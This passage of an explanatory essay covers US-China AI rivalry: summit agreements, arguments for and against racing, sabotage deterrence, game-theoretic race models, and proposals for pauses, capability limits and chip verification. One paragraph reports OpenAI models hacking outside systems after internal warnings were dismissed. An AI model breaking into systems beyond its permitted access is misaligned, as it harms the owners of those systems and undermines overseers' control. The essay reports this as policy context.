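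The recommendation could also have intensified the rivalry it was meant to respond to. If Chinese officials concluded from it that American experts expected AGI to be decisive, they might have valued winning more. In the contest model, this would raise the optimal level of spending for both sides.

The public evidence fits a long competition over chips, industry and influence better than a state-funded sprint to AGI. Secret programmes could change that assessment, and so could a decision by Xi, because the Chinese government can redirect its companies much faster than Congress can appropriate money.

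### What Trump and Xi have agreed

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Trump said the United States was still "not going to be putting on brakes" on AI development and estimated its lead at a year or more, perhaps two, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Dario Amodei's estimate is shorter, at six to twelve months.

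Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence gave him more room to approve the talks. Chan still considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would check it.

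Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI because the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. The announcement was still a change for Trump, who had long argued that regulation would help China. According to Taiwan's United Daily News, the governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first round in September.

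None of these agreements limits spending or the size of a training run, but the incident channel could still prevent a crisis. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, gives the example of one country's AI agents accidentally breaking into the other's infrastructure, when neither government has a clear way to assure the other that it was not an attack. The investor Stephen Wu adds that the channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

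The US and China continued to compete over chips during the talks. The US rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day the leaders met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times reported.

### The case for spending to stay ahead

Supporters of a race believe that somebody will build superintelligence whatever the United States does, so American restraint would only change who builds it first. Trump has said that whoever wins the race for superintelligence will win, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Marile companii americane din domeniul AI au semnat la Casa Albă* (2026), which cites CNN. Bessent argues more narrowly that American laboratories need to keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, such as cyberattacks.

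Aschenbrenner adds that a lead is good for safety, because a country two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous model and still be first. A two-month lead is too short for that. He also expects a clear lead to make a deal with China possible, because China would have more reason to accept one once it could no longer expect to win.

Amodei made a related proposal in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, secure its supply chains and deny its adversaries advanced chips. It would then use its military superiority to deter them and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that cooperated. Amodei has since become the best-known advocate of slowing frontier development, but he still aims to stay ahead of China.

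These arguments support spending that widens the lead over China without prompting it to spend more. Protecting algorithms from theft does this, and export controls do too, at least for some years. A publicly announced national project is harder to judge, because it could discourage China or convince it that the prize is worth more.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists what the US government would need to do, besides training the AI, for the project to succeed: keep its lead, avoid war, keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, overcome technical limits, control its AI, turn better AI into power over other states, and prevent its own officials from abusing that power. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about uncontrolled AI, and they consider the project too dangerous to attempt. The table gives their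 ratings of four possible strategies.

| Strategy | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Coordinated international halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

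The ratings are their own judgements, and the low scores for a halt assume that countries could agree on one and enforce it. But the project has an advantage in the comparison, because one government-led developer could enforce safeguards and keep its model from spreading more easily than several competing companies could.

### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any rival, is also a reason not to race. A rival facing that prospect would have a strong reason to attack before the project succeeded. Racing also leaves less time to make sure that the AI obeys anyone. Even if it did obey, it would give the officials who controlled it enough power to threaten democracy at home. All three dangers grow with the advantage that superintelligence would give its owner.

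They conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. A prisoner's dilemma would be worse, because each state would then do better by racing whatever the other did. A numerical example shows why trust matters. Suppose each outcome is worth the following to a state:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 4 | 0 |
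| The state races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is more than two-thirds. Two governments with these preferences could therefore end up racing because each gave the other only a 50% chance of holding back. Inspections and talks could help by raising *p*, even without changing either government's goals.

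A supporter of racing can reply that the top two numbers are in the wrong order. A government that thinks it could win alone and keep control of the AI might value racing alone at 5, and it should then race whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman's answer depends on how likely the winner is to lose control, which nobody can measure well.

The argument also leaves out a wide range of outcomes in which AI could matter a great deal to intelligence and cyber operations without letting one state defeat another. A rival would then have much less reason to attack, and the government would still have a reason to spend. But that reason supports ordinary defence budgets, and trillions of dollars of public money would be difficult to justify without the claim that a lead would be decisive.

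### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases a theory of deterrence on the danger of attack. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect states to sabotage any rival's AI project that comes close to giving that rival dominance over them. A state could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

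If rivals would sabotage each other's AI projects, part of the money spent on a race would be wasted. A 50% chance that sabotage would stop a project halves the expected value of winning and, in the contest model, halves what each state should spend. A single huge data center campus would be especially exposed, since rivals can see it from space and could disable it in one attack.

Barnett and Scher doubt that the standoff would be stable. Security would have to be good enough to keep models from terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and disrupt each other's work. Each side also needs to see how far the other has progressed. That is easier while frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but it could become harder. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. About 33,000 H100s running at 35% utilisation could do that much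 computation in 100 days, and that many chips would be about 2% of the capacity of SpaceX's largest site.

Supporters of a national project also question whether the threat is credible. Bombing an American data centre would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and China might well prefer being second in AI to starting a war. Covert cyberattacks are more plausible, but they would usually delay a project rather than end it. A government could respond by spending more on security and spreading its chips over several sites, though this would slow the training run.

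### The cost to safety

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how a race to build AI affects caution. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance that the winner's AI does not cause a disaster equals the winner's safety level.

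How much the teams dislike each other also matters. The model measures this by enmity, *e*. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. At 0, it doesn't care who wins. If *n* teams compete and none knows anybody's capability, including its own, each chooses:

$$\text{safety} = \frac{\mu}{n \times e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. More teams and more hostility both make the teams less careful. The result is worse when the teams know everyone's capability, because then the runner-up knows exactly how much caution it must give up to win, and the leader has to respond. For two teams and a *μ* of 1, the chances of disaster are:

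| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The teams know nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| The teams know everybody's capability | 67% | 42% |

These percentages come from arbitrary starting values and do not predict what would happen with real AI. They do suggest that a government could increase the danger by describing its rival's success as a catastrophe, even if it spent nothing. Information also makes the race more dangerous in this model, which is a possible argument against inspections. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and the purpose of inspections is to support agreements.

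In the same model, when both teams know their capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by enmity, so doubling the lead doubles its caution, up to the maximum. This is the best reply to the objection and supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead gives time for safety, but only if extra spending widens the gap. If both states double their budgets and the gap stays the same, they spend more without making the race safer.

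A national project could also reduce the number of teams. If six developers became two, one in each country, safety would triple under the first formula. Greater hostility between the two countries could cancel some of that gain.

Competition does not make it impossible for an AI company to pause development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, at what it called a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). But it complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

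### Proposals to slow down or agree limits

On 30 November 2026, the heads of the two leading American developers each proposed ways to slow AI development. Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which would use up between an eighth and a quarter of what he estimates the lead over China to be. He also wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a model. Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. If only American companies had to wait, one such wait could use up as much as half of a six-month lead.

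Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI suggests setting the limits using perplexity, a measure closely related to pretraining loss, together with other tests.

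Diario TI points out that the OpenAI proposal relies on agreement between companies and does not specify the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Perplexity is also hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from reasoning. A limit on capability would still affect budgets differently from a limit on chips, because once a developer reached the capability limit, a larger training run would be worth little, whoever paid for it. The developer might spend the money on safety or cheaper models instead.

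The White House accord that six companies signed in September requires less of them. It has no penalties for companies that skip the promised audits and board reviews, and it does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

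Some members of Congress want to go much further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Like Sanders's bill on public ownership, it will lapse in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called a pause and a ban "our top priority in Congress", according to VOA. Critics would object that a ban only in the United States would leave China free to continue developing advanced AI.

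Belfield's proposals are meant to answer that objection. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would check that each country regulated its frontier developers. Under a separate agreement, only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Inspectors might send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer would suggest that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, so inspectors would not need to see what it was computing.

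Controlling chips may be easier than controlling nuclear materials. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear export rules cover, whereas many steps in chip production have only one to three companies. But the scheme assumes that frontier AI will keep needing huge numbers of advanced chips. Better algorithms would weaken it, and so would a Chinese chip industry that didn't need imports. Trump said in November that if the United States stops selling chips to China, "they'll make them themselves".

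Barnett and Scher propose building the ability to stop AI development, which they call an "Off Switch", before countries agree on whether to use it. This could appeal to a government that intends to keep racing, since the monitoring involved would help it detect a rival's secret projects, though the government would have to accept the same monitoring of its own projects.

### What rivalry has produced so far

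In the United States, rivalry has mostly produced measures that cost the Treasury little. The Pentagon's request for $46 billion is the main sign that this could change, but Congress has not agreed to it.

Lighter regulation is harder to credit to rivalry alone. Trump regularly cites China when he rejects new rules, but AI companies also lobby against many of them, and he might have rejected them even without the rivalry. Export controls are better evidence that rivalry drives policy, because they reduce sales for powerful American companies. But that policy has also gone back and forth. The government allowed H200 sales, then tightened the rules on rented chips less than a year later.

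Trump's latest demands follow the same pattern. He said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that tried, according to KJZZ. This could keep more computing in the United States, but the companies would pay for it. It could also slow them down if they have run out of sites at home with enough power.

China's national chip fund raised about 70% more in 2024, after two rounds of American export controls, than it had in 2019. The fund is older than the controls and was already growing, so the controls probably explain only part of the increase. Still, this is the clearest case of one state's action raising another's spending on AI. The money is going into factories, and it will lead to larger Chinese training runs only if those factories can produce competitive chips and memory.
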